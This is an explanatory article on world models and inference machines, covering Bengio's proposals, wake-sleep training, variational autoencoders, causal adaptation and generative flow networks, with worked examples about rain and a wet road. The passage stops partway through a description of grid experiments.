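# World models and inference machines: Yoshua Bengio's proposals, and whether language models learn models of the world

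## What world models and inference machines are

A world model describes some part of the world and how it changes, and can be used to make predictions. Street maps and the equations behind weather forecasts are modest examples. Inference means working out answers, or the probabilities of answers, from a world model and a question. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Mila institute in Quebec and one of the founders of deep learning, uses "inference machine" to mean a neural network that has learned to do this for a given world model.

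Research on world models and inference machines addresses two main questions. The first, about design, is whether an AI system should keep its knowledge of the world and its inference in separate parts. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023), Bengio and Hu argued that it should, and that language models reason less reliably because they combine the two. The second, about fact, is whether language models already have a world model even though nobody built one into them. In a 2024 talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas asked whether networks that learn to generate text build representations of what the text means, and perhaps of the world it describes.

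Researchers disagree sharply about whether language models learn models of the world. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes the two camps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regards text as a projection of the world, from which a network learns a compressed and usable representation. Others, including Subbarao Kambhampati, attribute the success of language models to approximate retrieval from a huge memorised store. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning hold that a system that learns from language alone will never come near human intelligence. If training on text already yields a usable world model, there is one less reason to build a separate one, though researchers would still want a model they can inspect and correct.

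### How language models learn

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text, such as "It rained all night and the road is", and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, "wet", and shifts each adjustable number slightly to make "wet" more probable. It repeats this over text on the scale of the internet. Developers then add fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at some task.

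*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the training text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Learning to predict the next token may therefore produce a representation of things like roads or weather, even though the task doesn't call for one. That would be an implicit world model, one acquired through training on another task. If it exists, it is stored in the network's adjustable numbers and shows up in its activations, the intermediate results it computes between the text and the prediction.

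### Rain and a wet road

Suppose it rains on one day in five, so P(rain) = 0.2. Rain leaves the road wet nine times out of ten, so P(wet | rain) = 0.9, where the bar means "given". The road is also wet on one in ten days without rain, so P(wet | no rain) = 0.1. Multiplying out gives the probability of every combination of rain or no rain with a wet or dry road.

| | Wet road | Dry road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
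| Rain | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| No rain | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Someone looks out in the morning and sees a wet road. Only the column for wet roads is still in play, and rain accounts for 0.18 of its 0.26:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, with the table as the world model and the division as the inference. The 0.69 is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the data. (A dry road would have lowered it to 0.02/0.74, about 0.03.) Rain is a latent variable here because nobody saw it fall, and we suppose it to explain the wet road.

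A wet road makes rain more probable because the rain hypothesis fits it nine times as well as the no-rain hypothesis, 0.9 against 0.1. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Craig Smith, Bengio applied the same idea to scientific theories, describing a theory's output as a measure of how well any given data fit it. A hypothesis can therefore be a whole world model as well as a single fact. When the hypotheses are world models, the posterior spreads probability over the rival models.

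Now a neighbour hoses the road. The road is certainly wet, but the probability of rain stays at 0.2, because watering a road does not cause rain. Hosing the road is an intervention, which forces a variable to take a value. We write this as P(rain | do(road = wet)) = 0.2, where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation.

The table alone cannot supply that figure. A world in which wet roads cause rain would produce the same four numbers, up to rounding, if the road were wet with probability 0.26 and rain followed on 69% of wet days and 3% of dry ones. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart by watching, but in the second one, wetting the road with a hose would raise the probability of rain to 0.69. Getting the figure right also requires knowing that rain wets the road and that a wet road does not cause rain. A model that specifies which variables affect which others in this way is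 a causal model. Bengio and Hu describe it as an exponentially large family of probability distributions, one for each choice of intervention. Each yes/no variable can be left alone, forced to yes or forced to no, so twenty variables give about 3.5 billion cases. Two variables give nine, and the rain model covers them all with three probabilities and the direction of causation.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models learn by observing, since they train on a fixed record of text, and that purpose-built world models have the structure needed for intervention. It concedes that a purpose-built model may pick up spurious correlations if it learns only from passive data. The claim about language models fits next-token training better than the reinforcement learning that now follows it, where the model's own actions have results.

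Inference in the road example takes only one division. With thirty unobserved yes/no causes, though, exact inference by listing would have to go through more than a billion combinations, and classical search methods start again with each new question. Amortised inference does the long computation once, in training. For the road, a programmer would draw thousands of imaginary days from the table, give a network only the state of the road, and score the probability of rain that it outputs. Under the usual scoring rules, the answers with the best average score are 0.69 for a wet road and 0.03 for a dry one. The trained network is now an inference machine and produces those figures at once, without doing the division. Bengio and Hu note that only computing time limits the supply of practice days, because the days come from the world model and not from real data.

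The network is fast, but it doesn't adjust when the chance of rain changes. In a rainy season with P(rain) = 0.5, the correct answer for a wet road becomes 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Anyone with the table can find this by changing one entry and dividing again, but the network keeps giving 0.69 until someone retrains it. It will also give 0.69 for the hosed road if no hoses were used on the days it was trained on.

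### What people mean by "world model"

In 2025, Quanta Magazine compared a world model to a computational snow globe that an AI system carries inside itself. It listed LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Bengio among those who think such models are essential. They do not all mean the same thing by the term, which has at least four meanings in current use.

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a world model predicts the next state for use in control. It takes the current state and an action and gives the probabilities of possible next states, p(next state | state, action). The policy picks the action. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) popularised this usage with a two-part agent. A large network first learned to model the environment, and a small controller then used that network to learn its task.

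People who work on images and video more often use "world model" to mean a simulator. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) lists three kinds: generators of explicit 3D scenes, video generators that approximate physical dynamics, and interactive environments such as Google DeepMind's Genie series. A generator that produces a clip of rain darkening the asphalt would count, whether or not it represents anything like the figure 0.9.

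In a third usage, from cognitive science and probabilistic programming, a world model is an explicit causal theory that a person could read. The rain model with its arrow is an example, and Bengio's usage is closest to this one. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a language model to translate sentences into statements of such a theory, and probabilistic inference to do the reasoning.

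Researchers who study the internals of trained networks use "world model" in a weaker sense, to mean an internal encoding of the state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) formally define this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Their definition does not require the network to predict the effect of any action, and the 2018 network does not necessarily contain a world model under it. Two researchers may therefore agree about how a system works but disagree about whether it "has a world model", because they define the term differently.

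Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet gone through peer review, tried to get round the problem by sorting world models according to what they can do. Their levels are:

- L1, the Predictor, forecasts one step ahead: given the road at noon, its state at one o'clock.
- L2, the Simulator, chains such steps into a long forecast that someone can use for a decision, such as how the street will look by evening with the drain open or blocked. The forecast has to stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly when an action or premise changes, and obey the laws of its domain.
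- L3, the Evolver, revises the model itself when its predictions keep failing. Confronted with wet roads on dry Tuesdays, it would trace the failure to a street-cleaning lorry, add the lorry to the model for good, and test the new version before relying on it.

The step from L1 to L2 is large because small errors compound. If each step of a forecast has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a hundred-step forecast has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. Chu and colleagues stress that the levels are stages of capability, so one system may work at different levels from moment to moment. They give token-by-token generation as an example of L1, which leaves open how high a level a language model can reach when a task requires it.

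### Four standards for an implicit world model

The levels grade a world model that is already known to exist. With a language model, people first have to establish that there is one. Good predictions are not enough to show this. Li and colleagues imagine a program that correctly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a list, and it would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game. The same doubt applies to the rain network, since 0.69 and 0.03 could come from a stored table or from two stored answers. Better evidence falls under four standards, each more demanding than the last: readability, use, coherence and transfer.

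A network meets the standard of *readability* if a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can recover the state of the world from the network's activations. Li and colleagues write this as φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where α is the process that turns the world into text, f₁ is the part of the network that turns text into activations, g is the probe, and φ₁ describes the world directly. The probe's output must match the direct description, or in practice match it nearly always. If a road is wet, for example, the probe should output "wet" when the network processes text about that road. The probe has to be simple, often just a weighted sum, because a more complex one might compute the state itself instead of reading it from the activations.

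Even a simple probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. If the text contains the words "the road is wet", the probe may only be recovering information that was already in the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it off the input. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about geography. The researchers call a world model "emergent" only if it cannot be read off the output either, since a network trained to report whether roads are wet can hardly avoid representing that information.

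A network may also encode information in its activations that does not affect its output. The standard of *use* requires the output to depend on the encoded state, which researchers test by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 network that predicted Amazon reviews one character at a time and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative continuations when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found language models that encoded a small map equally well with and without worked examples, but relied on the map more when given the examples.

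*Coherence* is a matter of how the states hang together. A network should treat situations that are the same in the world as the same, and different ones as different. "The rain stopped at six and the road hasn't dried" and "The road is still wet from the rain that ended at six" describe one situation, so any continuation should be about as probable after either. A road wet from rain and a road wet from a hose, on the other hand, may call for the same next word now and part company only when the story reaches the roofs. A network that has merged the two will go wrong there, perhaps pages later, even if a probe for wetness works perfectly and edits to it have the right effect. (The long-horizon coherence that Chu and colleagues require at L2 is something else: whether a forecast stays usable as its steps accumulate.)

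The last standard, *transfer*, is that the states support new tasks and interventions. The rainy season and the hose both test this, and the network that had only learned to output 0.69 fails both tests. The formal criteria of Li and colleagues do not cover transfer, since they leave the effects of actions to later work.

Transfer also covers two separate abilities, answering new questions about a familiar world and building a model of an unfamiliar one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, describes two systems with the same correct map of six places and the same search procedure. Both can find any route on the map, including routes nobody has asked for before. But when each receives a full report of a new set of passages between the same places, only one can turn it into a new map. Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference. A language model's success at the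 first ability therefore does not show that it has the second.

The standards are ordered by difficulty, but a model need not meet them in order. Contradictory answers can reveal incoherence without anyone training a probe. A model can also meet a standard on some inputs and fail it on others. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have at most a "local" world model, which operates only on certain kinds of input. They also think many networks may combine a world model with rules of thumb.

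## Learned inference and causal structure, 1995 to 2020

Neural networks with one part for a world model and another for inference first appeared in 1995. Researchers spent the following decades working out how to train the two parts together and how much accuracy the fast inference part loses. From 2017, Bengio argued that the world model should consist of many small pieces, preferably causal ones.

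### Wake-sleep training

In *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) trained a network with two sets of connections between the same units. The generative connections run down from hidden units to the data, such as the pixels of an image, and serve as the world model. The recognition connections run up from the data to the hidden units and do the inference. In a network for the wet road, the generative connections would encode P(rain) = 0.2 and P(wet | rain) = 0.9, and the recognition connections would give rain a probability of 0.69 when the road is wet.

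Nobody tells the network what its hidden units stand for, so neither side has a correct partner to learn from. Training alternates between two phases:

- In the wake phase the network receives a real image. The recognition connections compute a probability for each hidden unit, and the unit switches on or off at random with that probability. The training program then adjusts the generative connections so that each layer becomes more likely to reproduce the layer below it. The change to the connection from unit k down to unit j is ε·s_k·(s_j − p_j), where ε is a small step size, s is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, and p_j is the probability that the generative connections gave to unit j being on.
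- In the sleep phase there is no image. The generative connections run from the top down and produce an invented one, which Hinton and colleagues call a fantasy. The program has a record of the hidden states behind the fantasy, and it adjusts the recognition connections to make them more likely to recover those states.

The sleep phase resembles training on imaginary days drawn from the rain table, except that the world model is still changing. Early in training, the fantasies it generates look little like real data, so the recognition connections learn from unrealistic examples.

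The recognition side also has a limit that training cannot remove. It sets the hidden units in a layer independently of one another, which takes n probabilities for n units instead of 2ⁿ − 1. Suppose that rain and hosing each happen independently on one day in ten, and that each always wets the road and nothing else does. On a wet day, each has a probability of 0.53. Both happen on only 5% of wet days, and at least one happens on every wet day. Two independent units set at 0.53 would give 28% to "both" and 22% to "neither", even though "neither" is impossible on a wet day. Such units miss the pattern that statisticians call "explaining away", in which learning that it rained makes it less likely that the wet road was also hosed.

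Wake-sleep training partly avoids this problem by changing the world model. Among generative models that fit the data equally well, the wake phase favours those whose posterior the recognition connections can express. So although the generative and recognition connections have separate weights, the limits of inference still affect what the network learns about the world.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on small images of handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, one per digit, on 700 examples each, and assigned each new image to the digit whose network described it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8%, against 6.7% for matching each image to its nearest stored example. A conventional network trained with labels reached 5.6% at best, even with its settings tuned on the test images.

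A "Helmholtz machine" is any network that fits a generative model to data in this general way. It is named after the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed that perception relies on generative models. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) replaced the random hidden states of one such network with averages, then trained it by backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each connection contributes to an error.

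### Variational autoencoders and the amortisation gap

The wake and sleep phases do not reduce quite the same error, since each measures the mismatch between the recognition side and the true posterior in the opposite direction. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), trains both sides on a single quantity. An encoder turns data x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over latent variables z, and a decoder gives the probability p(x | z) of the data given those variables. Training pushes up a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

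log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the actual data when the encoder supplies z. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains that the KL term acts as regularisation by keeping the encoder's output near the prior p(z), the probabilities of the latent variables before any data are observed.

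For the wet road, p(x) is 0.26 and its natural logarithm is −1.35. An encoder that outputs 0.5 for rain gives a bound of −1.43, while the correct output of 0.69 gives a bound equal to the log of p(x). In general, the gap between the bound and the log of p(x) equals the divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior.

*Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) explains that the encoder amortises inference, which avoids a computationally intensive search for the best q at every data point. But this introduces the amortisation gap, the extra error from using the encoder's output instead of the best distribution a search could find. The 0.08 lost by answering 0.5 is entirely due to the amortisation gap, because a single yes/no probability can take any value, including 0.69. Independent units for rain and the hose lose accuracy because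 no setting of them matches the posterior. Researchers call this error the approximation gap, and the total error is the sum of the two gaps.

Cremer and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps on image collections. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each gap made up nearly half the error. The amortisation gap was the larger of the two on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, and much larger on CIFAR, a set of photographs. A bigger encoder reduced the total error, mainly by narrowing the amortisation gap. So the fast network was the main weakness in these tests, and it mattered more on harder data.

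One remedy is to refine the encoder's answer by search, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests, though the search uses up some of the time that amortisation saved. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues instead that an overly flexible encoder hurts generalisation, and that limiting its capacity stops both networks from overfitting the training set. Overfitting seems less of a concern for an inference machine trained on examples from a finished world model, because the model can keep generating new ones.

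### The consciousness prior

Better encoders do not make the latent variables meaningful. A variational autoencoder may spread "rain" over dozens of numbers, none of which has a meaning anyone could name. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed an assumption that should push a learner towards variables like the concepts people talk about. A conscious thought, like a sentence, involves only a few concepts but can be true with very high probability ("if it rains, the road gets wet"). He concluded that knowledge at this level should consist of many dependencies, each involving few variables.

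The mathematical form is a sparse factor graph:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = (1/Z) ∏ⱼ fⱼ(Sⱼ)

Each factor fⱼ scores the combinations of a small group of variables Sⱼ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A full table for twenty yes/no variables has 1,048,575 free entries, while thirty three-variable factors need 240 numbers in total. But a small factor cannot capture a pattern that depends on ten variables at once. Bengio describes the result as a very rough approximation of the world that helps an agent plan and reason.

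In Bengio's design, one network turns observations into a large "unconscious" state. An attention mechanism then selects a few elements of that state, taking account of memory and the previous thought. The selection is partly random so that the system can explore different interpretations. The system makes predictions only about the selected elements. Bengio's example is a pile of blocks that is about to fall. Nobody can predict the resulting picture pixel by pixel, but it may be easy to predict whether the blocks will land on the table or off it.

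The 2019 revision of the paper distinguishes the sparse graph, which concerns beliefs about the world, from attention, which is part of the inference process. This distinction anticipates Bengio's later proposals. The paper does not settle how to train attention. If attention were rewarded only for accurate prediction, it would select trivially predictable things, and the learner would learn nothing from them. The paper reports no experiments and recommends starting with toy problems.

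The attention bottleneck has a counterpart in global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processors in parallel, for tasks such as recognising faces or finding one's way. Dehaene (2026), a neuroscientist who helped develop a neural version of the theory, describes the workspace as having limited capacity. Only one coalition of processors can send its output there at a time, and the workspace broadcasts that output to all the others.

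*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) names this theory as one of two inspirations for the consciousness prior. The other is Daniel Kahneman's division of thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Both are in the 2019 revision, but the original text of September 2017 mentions neither and starts from a general notion of consciousness as awareness of a few things at a time. Bengio uses the theory for its account of information flow and sets aside subjective experience. (In 2026 researchers reported workspace-like structure in a language model.)

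### From a theory of thought to design principles

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) expanded this one assumption into a research programme. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Every learner needs such biases, because many different rules fit any finite set of data. Convolutional networks, for example, treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Goyal and Bengio call these preferences "training data in disguise", since a learner that lacks a particular bias can often compensate with more data.

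They argue that deep learning already handles System 1 tasks well and that the missing biases belong to System 2. A driver on the usual route home can chat with a passenger, but a roadblock demands full attention, and people cope with such surprises by recombining what they already know. The workspace helps to explain how. If a module that smells smoke and one that sees flames must both report "fire" through the same narrow channel, they need a common code, and other modules can then use the message whatever its source. Their main proposals, with the road as illustration, are:

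- High-level variables play a causal role. "Rain" earns its place in the model by wetting roads.
- Changes in the data come from interventions on one or a few variables, such as a hose or a change of season.
- Knowledge is general. A rule about water and surfaces should apply to any street, without separate learning for each.
- Each dependency involves few variables, as in the consciousness prior.
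- Explanations use short causal chains, even when the events are far apart in time.
- Context and goals influence processing at every level, alongside the signals coming in from the senses.

Goyal and Bengio also propose learning at several speeds, slowly for stable facts about the world and quickly for whatever has just changed. They present their proposals as hypotheses with partial support, and say that how to combine them efficiently in one system is an open question. Of these, Bengio's group had already directly tested the preference for causal variables and local changes.

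### Causal direction and the speed of adaptation

A model can store the rain table in a causal factorisation, as P(rain), P(wet | rain) and P(wet | no rain), or in a reversed one, as P(wet), P(rain | wet) and P(rain | dry). When the rainy season raises P(rain) from 0.2 to 0.5, no other number changes in the causal version, but all three change in the reversed version: P(wet) rises from 0.26 to 0.50, P(rain | wet) from 0.69 to 0.90, and P(rain | dry) from 0.03 to 0.10.

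In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) generalised this count. If the cause and effect each take N values, a change in the distribution of the cause alters N − 1 free parameters in the correct factorisation and up to N² − 1 in the reversed one. With ten values, that is 9 against 99. The correct model has fewer parameters to relearn, so it should adapt faster, from fewer examples.

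To test this, they created artificial worlds in which A causes B and each variable has ten values. They trained a model of each direction on a lot of data, then randomly changed the distribution of A, kept P(B | A) the same, and updated both models on new examples. They tested 100 changes to each of 100 worlds, or 10,000 in total. The model with the correct causal direction typically adapted faster. Its lead was greatest in the first 10 to 20 examples and disappeared once both models had seen enough data.

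Bengio and colleagues then used the speed of adaptation to find the causal direction. The program started with a probability of 0.5 that A causes B. After each short run of examples from a changed world, it raised the probability of whichever model had predicted them better while adapting. It reached the correct answer within 500 such runs, without information about what had changed. In another experiment, the program received only two mixtures of A and B, and it learned to unmix them as well as find the causal direction. All these worlds were synthetic and very small, and in the main experiments the change always affected the cause. If P(B | A) changes instead, the correct model has up to 90 parameters to adjust, against 99 for the reverse model, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage would shrink.

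The causal model's advantage in adaptation speed can reverse. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) that counting the parameters that must change proves little, because the usual guarantees for gradient training depend instead on the distance between the old and new parameters. When the cause's distribution changes, the squared distance is at least K times greater for the model that reverses cause and effect, where K is the number of values each variable can take. When something forces the effect to a new distribution, the distance may be shorter for either model.

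The road example is small enough to work this out. Up to a constant factor, the squared distance is the sum of the squared changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), over all the numbers a model stores.

| Change | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy season: P(rain) goes from 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Hose leaves the road wet on 50% of days, whatever the weather | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Hose leaves the road wet on 99% of days, whatever the weather | 51.9 | 41.5 |

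In the last row, the reversed model is closer to its target because it stores the probability of a wet road only once. The causal model stores one such probability for rainy days and another for days without rain, and it must move both to 0.99.

Le Priol and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with twenty values per variable. With worlds generated as in the 2019 paper, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model was still faster on an average that gave both kinds of change equal weight. With a more symmetrical way of generating worlds, the causal model adapted only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after changes to the effect. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) later compared larger models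 and reported that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured ones, with updates concentrated in the modules that the intervention had affected.

Speed of adaptation is therefore an unreliable guide to causal direction unless the learner also works out which variable changed. But causal models also help predict the effects of interventions. A model in which wet roads cause rain would wrongly predict that hosing the road changes the chance of rain.

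Finding the right causal structure gets much harder with more variables. With two variables, the choice is between two arrows, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs without loops. Bengio and colleagues proposed storing a separate probability for each possible arrow, which keeps the number of probabilities manageable. However, separate probabilities cannot represent that one arrow is likely only if another is absent. The independent recognition units had the same weakness with rain and the hose. Generative flow networks, which Bengio's group developed from 2021, avoid this weakness by building whole graphs one arrow at a time.

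## Generative flow networks, 2021 to 2022

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object through a series of random steps, so that the probability of building each object is proportional to a reward the user defines. The object might be a causal graph built one arrow at a time, a molecule assembled from fragments or a string of symbols. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) and tried it on drug candidates.

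A GFlowNet performs Bayesian inference when its reward comes from a world model. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding each hypothesis with its prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the trained network then draws hypotheses from the posterior. In the wet-road example, the rewards would be 0.18 for "rain" and 0.08 for "no rain", as in the rain table, so the network would output "rain" in 69% of draws. This is why Bengio and Hu later proposed GFlowNets as a way to train inference machines.

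### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet aims to produce each object x with probability

P(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z = Σ R(x′) over all possible objects x′

A perfect GFlowNet outputs each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is a positive reward and Z is the sum of the rewards for all objects. Suppose the objects are the four two-bit strings, with rewards of 1 for 00, 2 for 01, 3 for 10 and 4 for 11. Then Z = 10, and the network outputs 11 in 40% of draws. Calculating Z is infeasible for the 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs on ten variables, so the network has to reach the right probabilities without it.

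Reinforcement learning usually looks for the actions with the highest expected reward. A reward maximiser trained on the two-bit strings returns 11 every time. If the rewards are posterior weights, that answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, and the user never sees the alternatives. Variety also matters in drug discovery, where the reward is often a quick estimate and the top-scoring molecule may fail in the laboratory. Users who want a narrower search can raise the reward to a power. With R⁴ as the reward, 11 appears in 72% of draws.

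Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, also samples in proportion to reward if the chain runs long enough. A typical version keeps one current object and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that raises the reward, and accepts one that lowers it with probability equal to the new reward divided by the old. MCMC becomes slow when regions of high reward, known as modes, lie far apart. If the current object has a reward of 0.5, the chain accepts a change to one with a reward of 0.001 only about once in 500 tries, and it may have to pass through many such low-reward objects to reach the next mode.

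A GFlowNet searches during training, then builds each object in a single pass. This is worthwhile only if the modes share structure that the network can learn. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues concede that without such structure, training would be as intractable as the MCMC search it replaces.

### States, actions and flow

A state is a partly or fully built object, and an action is one building step. The two-bit problem has seven states: the empty string, the one-bit strings 0 and 1, and the four finished strings. A trajectory is a path from the empty object to a finished one. No action undoes an earlier one, so trajectories cannot loop.

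In an analogy with water, ten units enter at the empty string and drain out through the finished strings, each taking as many units as its reward. The flow F(s) is the amount that passes through state s, and F(s → s′) is the amount that goes from s to s′. Three units must pass through 0 to supply 00 and 01, and seven must pass through 1.

The forward policy gives the probability of each next step:

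P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

| String | Reward | Probability of first bit | Probability of second bit | Probability of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 2 | 3/10 | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 7/10 | 3/7 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 4 | 7/10 | 4/7 | 0.4 |

The backward policy gives the probability of each possible previous step:

P_B(s | s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′)

A string built from left to right has only one possible previous state, so the backward policy always assigns that state a probability of 1. The backward policy matters when an object can be built in more than one order.

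Flows also give probabilities for incomplete objects. The flow of 7 through state 1, divided by the total flow of 10, is the total probability of all strings that begin with 1. About 6 × 10²⁹ hundred-bit strings begin with 1, and a well-trained network could estimate their total probability without listing any of them.

### Three conditions and a training loss

In any realistic problem, the network has to estimate the flows. Its first estimates are inconsistent with one another, and training reduces this inconsistency. Researchers have used three conditions to measure it.

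| Condition | Equation | Check on the two-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, for each state s | Σ F(s″ → s) = Σ F(s → s′) | 7 = 3 + 4 at state 1 |
| Detailed balance, for each action | F(s) P_F(s′ \| s) = F(s′) P_B(s \| s′) | 10 × 0.7 = 7 × 1 |
| Trajectory balance, for each complete trajectory ending in x | Z ∏ P_F(sₜ \| sₜ₋₁) = R(x) ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ \| sₜ) | 10 × 0.7 × 4/7 = 4 × 1 |

Flow matching and detailed balance also require the flow into each finished object to equal its reward. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues used flow matching, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues added detailed balance. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) proposed checking a whole path at once.

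If trajectory balance holds on every trajectory, the network samples each x with probability proportional to its reward, R(x). This follows from summing both sides of the equation over all the trajectories that end in x. The left side becomes Z times the probability of producing x. The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of those trajectories add up to 1. Dividing by Z gives P(x) = R(x)/Z.

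To turn the condition into a loss, Whitammer and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides and squared it:

L(τ) = ( ln [ Z ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) / (R(x) ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)) ] )²

Here τ is the trajectory and Z is a number that the program learns along with the network. Logarithms keep the errors comparable, since flows near the start of a long construction can be exponentially larger than flows near the end. Training goes as follows:

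1. Start with arbitrary values for the network's parameters and for ln Z.
2. Build an object by drawing actions from the forward policy, or from a more random version of it that explores more widely.
3. Look up the reward of the finished object and compute L(τ).
4. Adjust the parameters and ln Z slightly in the direction that lowers L(τ).
5. Repeat until the loss stays close to zero.

A policy that picks each bit by a fair coin toss produces 11 with probability 0.25. If Z has reached 10, the loss on that string is (ln(10 × 0.25 / 4))² = (ln 0.625)², or about 0.22. The loss on 00 is larger, at 0.84, because the policy produces that string 2.5 times as often as it should. One gradient step on 11, with a step size of 0.1 and Z held at 10, raises the probability of a 1 at each position from 0.5 to about 0.52 and reduces the loss on 11 to 0.14.

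### Objects with several build orders

In the earlier example of the wet road, rain and a hose each wet the road independently on one day in ten. An explanation of a wet road is a set of causes: {rain}, {hose} or {rain, hose}. Their prior probabilities are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and each set guarantees a wet road. Multiplying the priors by 100 gives rewards of 9, 9 and 1, which sum to Z = 19. The set {rain, hose} should therefore appear in 1/19 of draws, or 5.3%.

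A program can build {rain, hose} by adding either the rain or the hose first. If it treats the two orders as different objects and gives each the full reward of 1, the total becomes 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 and "both" appears in 10% of draws. The bias grows quickly with size, because ten parts can be added in up to 3,628,800 orders. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that such a policy samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of ways to build x. In molecule design, this would make large molecules exponentially more common than small ones, regardless of their reward.

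The backward policy removes the double counting by splitting the reward for having both causes between the two orders. If it assigns half to each, the flow through {rain} is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. From there, the forward policy stops with probability 9/9.5 and adds the hose with probability 0.5/9.5. Each first step has probability 1/2, so the chance of ending with both causes is 2 × 1/2 × 0.5/9.5 = 1/19, as required. An uneven split gives the same chance. For example, if the backward policy assigns the whole reward to the order that starts with rain, the flows through {rain} and {hose} become 10 and 9, and the chance of ending with both causes is still 1/19.

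Unlike the independent recognition units of the wake-sleep algorithm, the GFlowNet samples its answer about rain before its answer about the hose, so the second answer can depend on the first. A rule against stopping at the empty set excludes the impossible answer "neither".

A user can fix the backward policy, for instance by making all previous states equally likely, or let the network learn it. With a fixed policy, exactly one set of flows fits the rewards. Learning the policy allows many correct solutions, and Whitammer and colleagues found that training on a 64 × 64 grid was much faster when the policy was learned. On large grids, their networks tended to take all the steps in one direction and then all the steps in the other, perhaps because that pattern is simple to represent.

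### The grid and molecule experiments

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues first tested their method on a problem small enough that they could know the right answer. The program starts in one corner of a four-dimensional grid with eight positions per side, moves by increasing one coordinate at a time, and can stop at any point. A peak with a reward of about 2.5 lies near each of the 16 corners, on a plateau of about 0.5. Everywhere else the reward is R₀, which they set to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. A lower R₀ gives the program less incentive to cross the middle and discover the other peaks.

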